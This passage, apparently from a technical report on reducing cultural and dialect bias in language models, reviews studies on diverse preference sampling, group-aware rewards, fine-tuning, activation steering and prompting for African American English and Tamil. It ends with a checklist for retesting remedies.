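This is why adding more raters can't solve the problem alone. Suppose someone writes "I'm struggling with a loss" and all four of the model's replies are secular. A religious rater still has to pick one, and might choose it because it is warmer or shorter. A thousand more religious raters would make the estimate of those preferences more precise, but the data still wouldn't show whether they would prefer a religious reply.

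### Giving raters answers that differ

Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which one kind of answer in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. To do this, they ask one model to write all four answers together and tell it that the answers should "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented one from 30% to 53%.

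To find out whether this helps training, the researchers made three datasets from the requests in PRISM. One had four ordinary answers to each request from a single model, one had PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and one had four deliberately different answers to each request from a single model. GPT-4o simulated a rater who always chose answers by one value, such as preferring the more traditional answer. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B expressed the chosen value better after DPO than before, where 50% means no change.

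| Preferred value | One model, ordinary answers | 21 models, ordinary answers | One model, varied answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

Varied answers from one model worked better than ordinary answers from 21 models. The researchers tried four training methods on two sizes of Llama, and the varied answers gave the best result in 31 of 32 combinations, although some gains were small.

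GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and scored the trained models. Using the same judge for all three datasets makes the comparison between them fair, but it doesn't establish that religious people would like the model trained on traditional answers. A model asked for a traditional answer may write a caricature of one. The answers also vary only in the ways the instruction mentions. Four answers with different values could all be in formal Standard English, so a developer who wants to learn about dialect or formality has to ask for answers that differ in them.

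### Keeping disagreement in the reward

Even with varied answers and a broad pool, a single reward model still merges everyone's preferences. Suppose group A makes up 70% of raters and group B 30%, and a separate reward model for each group gives these scores:

| | Group A | Group B | Weighted average | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer X | 2.0 | −1.0 | 1.1 | −1.0 |
| Answer Y | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

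Training on the average favours X, which group B dislikes. A developer could instead train on the lower of the two scores, which favours Y.

This rule can pick a different answer even when no group's preferences have changed. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, adding the same amount to all of a group's scores doesn't change its predicted choices. But if we add 2 to both of group B's scores, X's lower score becomes 1.0 while Y's stays at 0.8, so X wins. The developer therefore has to put the groups on a common scale, for example by setting the average score of the starting model's answers to zero for each group. Choosing that scale is partly a moral decision, because it determines how much one group's complaint counts against another's.

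Separate scores also require more data. Community Alignment has 2,582 requests with at least ten raters each, so researchers can see where people disagree. Its median rater completed 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM, so learning individual preferences is more practical.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning requires few resources, but its effects can spread unexpectedly. Cultural tags improved results on some benchmarks but not others, counterfactual training reduced dialect bias for only some traits, and training on survey answers reduced errors for some people but increased them for others.

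An experiment with Tamil also had mixed results. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026), researchers replaced 2,000 of 24,000 English training examples with Tamil ones. This raised Tamil performance on the tasks those examples covered by 7.9 points, while English performance stayed stable. English examples alone raised accuracy on Tamil mathematics from 56% to 84%, but English examples of a retrieval task lowered Tamil retrieval from 94% to 67%. The English retrieval score moved by less than 3 points, so a developer who tested only in English would have missed the decline in Tamil.

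Kou and colleagues used preference pairs to teach a small model, OLMo 2 1B, to match a user's dialect. Their measure is 0 if the model's replies to African American English and Standard English versions of a request are equally standard, and 1 if the replies differ as much as the requests do. Simply rewarding dialect replies over standard ones raised this score by 0.04 on dialect features that weren't in the training data. But the model also started using dialect in replies to Standard English users, and its replies to Singlish users had 2.6 times as many of the trained features as the requests did.

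They then designed pairs that teach three preferences:

- For a dialect user, a reply with about as much dialect as the request is better than a standard reply.
- For a dialect user, that reply is also better than one with dialect in every sentence.
- For a Standard English user, a standard reply is better than one full of dialect.

The measure rose by 0.17 with no detectable increase in dialect for Standard English users, and the model did no worse on a test of instruction following. However, the method failed three of the five criteria the researchers set in advance. Replies to AAE users used dialect features only 17% as densely as the users' requests did, and some dialect remained when users explicitly asked for Standard English. On the larger Qwen3 8B, the measure rose by just 0.02.

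The same researchers warn that uniform replies don't prove equal treatment. In ten open model families, post-training made replies to informal users more standard, whichever variety of English the users wrote in. But the DPO step still favoured replies that matched British or Australian spelling over replies that matched AAE or Singlish, by about 2% per token after adjusting for length and starting probability. The planned analysis gave a clear result in only two families. Prestige may also not be the cause, because the British and Australian replies were matched on spelling and the AAE and Singlish replies on grammar and vocabulary.

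### Steering the model as it runs

A developer can also change a model's behaviour without training it. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, from July 2026, tests this on six open models. The researchers took 17,479 tweets in African American English (AAE), had Google's Gemini translate them into Standard English, and split both versions into a beginning and an ending. Each model then saw an AAE beginning and had to choose between the AAE ending and the Standard English one.

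The models chose how to continue the text and did not edit it, despite the title. A language model wrote the standard endings, which may make them easier for other models to predict.

To build the steering vector, the researchers ran 7,000 pairs of beginnings through each model and saved its activations at the last token. At each layer, they subtracted the activations for the standard version from those for the AAE version, averaged the differences, and scaled the result to a length of 1. The resulting vector, v, points from standard text towards AAE.

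They chose the layers with a method like Yahia and colleagues' activation patching, adding the noise to AAE features such as "finna". They kept the four layers whose restored activations did most to increase the preference for the AAE ending. When the model runs, software changes the activations at those layers for every token:

new activations = old activations + s × w × v

Here s is the overall strength and w is the layer's weight, which is larger for layers with a larger effect. The researchers chose s using 1,000 pairs and tested it on 2,000 others. They compared steering against low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of extra weights.

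| Model | AAE endings chosen, unchanged | After LoRA | After steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 39% | 45% | 58% |
| Phi-3 | 33% | 43% | 57% |
| Mistral Small | 30% | 42% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 44% | 51% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 | 43% | 52% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41% | 54% | 65% |

Steering hardly affected how often the models chose standard endings after standard beginnings. Scores on MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems changed by at most 2.5 points. At the highest strength, however, Phi-4 chose the standard ending after a standard beginning 68% of the time, down from 89%. Even at the chosen strength, Phi-3's perplexity on standard text, a measure of how poorly it predicts the text, rose by 19%.

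Three native AAE speakers also compared continuations of 200 tweets without knowing which came from the steered model. They judged the steered version a better match for the dialect 73% of the time and the original 10% of the time. They called the steered version exaggerated 5% of the time and the original 35% of the time. The speakers belonged to the research team, so outside judges should repeat this test.

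Without steering, Gemma chose the AAE ending 63% of the time in the paper's earlier audit but 43% of the time in the steering experiment. The researchers say the two experiments used different parts of the corpus, but chance would rarely move a rate based on 2,000 items by more than about 2 points. The gains within the steering experiment may still be real, but its absolute percentages are uncertain.

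Steering also made models more consistent when they labelled a tweet's sentiment in the two varieties. For Phi-4, agreement rose from 74% to 86%. The experiment didn't test whether models stopped linking AAE with laziness or low-prestige jobs, which is a separate problem from declining to write it. Many AAE speakers don't want an assistant to write AAE, so this kind of steering best suits drafting tools where the user turns it on.

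### Prompting and multi-agent review

People who can't access a model's weights can still change its instructions. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues, March 2026) compared three ways of changing the instructions on three models. The tests used 15 pairs of sentences in African American English (AAE) and Standard English, and eight tasks, such as assigning adjectives or a job to the writer.

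The first method prompted the model to answer as an unbiased linguistic analyst and ignore dialect. The second prompted it to reason step by step about whether its judgement depended on what the person said or how they said it. In the third, one agent wrote an answer, a second looked for stereotypes in it, and a third revised it. Another language model scored every answer for bias from 1 to 10. The table shows the average score for African American English (AAE) minus the average for Standard English, so zero means no gap.

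| Method | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.2 | Phi-4 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 2.03 | 1.19 | 0.25 |
| Unbiased analyst | 0.67 | 1.47 | 0.29 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.68 | 1.95 | 0.30 |
| Write, criticise, revise | 0.38 | 0.51 | −0.04 |

Asking a model to reason about its bias can make its decisions worse. With a plain prompt, Llama answered that it would trust the writers of 11 of the 15 standard sentences with an important task, and 7 of the 15 AAE ones. With step-by-step reasoning, the numbers were 14 and 2.

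Multi-agent review gave the smallest gap for all three models, but it takes three model calls instead of one. The evidence is also limited. Each average comes from 120 answers whose scores varied widely, so Llama's gap with a plain prompt has a margin of error of about ±0.6, and its increase to 1.47 could be chance. Some of Claude's improvement came from refusing tasks, which is sensible when the task is to call a stranger lazy but doesn't help someone who needs an answer. A language model used as the judge may also reward a revised answer for sounding careful and miss stereotypes it shares with the model that wrote it.

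### A checklist for the retest

After any of these remedies, the developer should repeat the original tests on the old and new versions of the model.

1. Set the targets before training, as Kou and colleagues did. Without their criteria, the rise in matching might have looked like a complete success.

2. Use texts the remedy has never touched. They should include new subjects, new writers and dialect features that were absent from the training data. Add informal Standard English and standard text with random errors as controls. When Bui and colleagues altered about half the words in standard German texts, the larger models were still more biased against real dialect on every trait except friendliness, so poor text quality alone couldn't explain the bias.

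3. Test both covert and overt bias, with separate and side-by-side ratings. Include a decision, such as choosing whom to interview.

4. Ask speakers of the variety to judge the replies. They should come from outside the project and not know which version wrote which reply. Ask whether a reply is useful and respectful as well as whether the dialect sounds right, and recruit enough people to include those who would rather read Standard English.

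5. Measure general ability for everyone. Run the same tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following in each variety and language, including those the remedy wasn't meant to affect. Report the results for each group separately, because an average can stay level while one group's gains hide another's losses.
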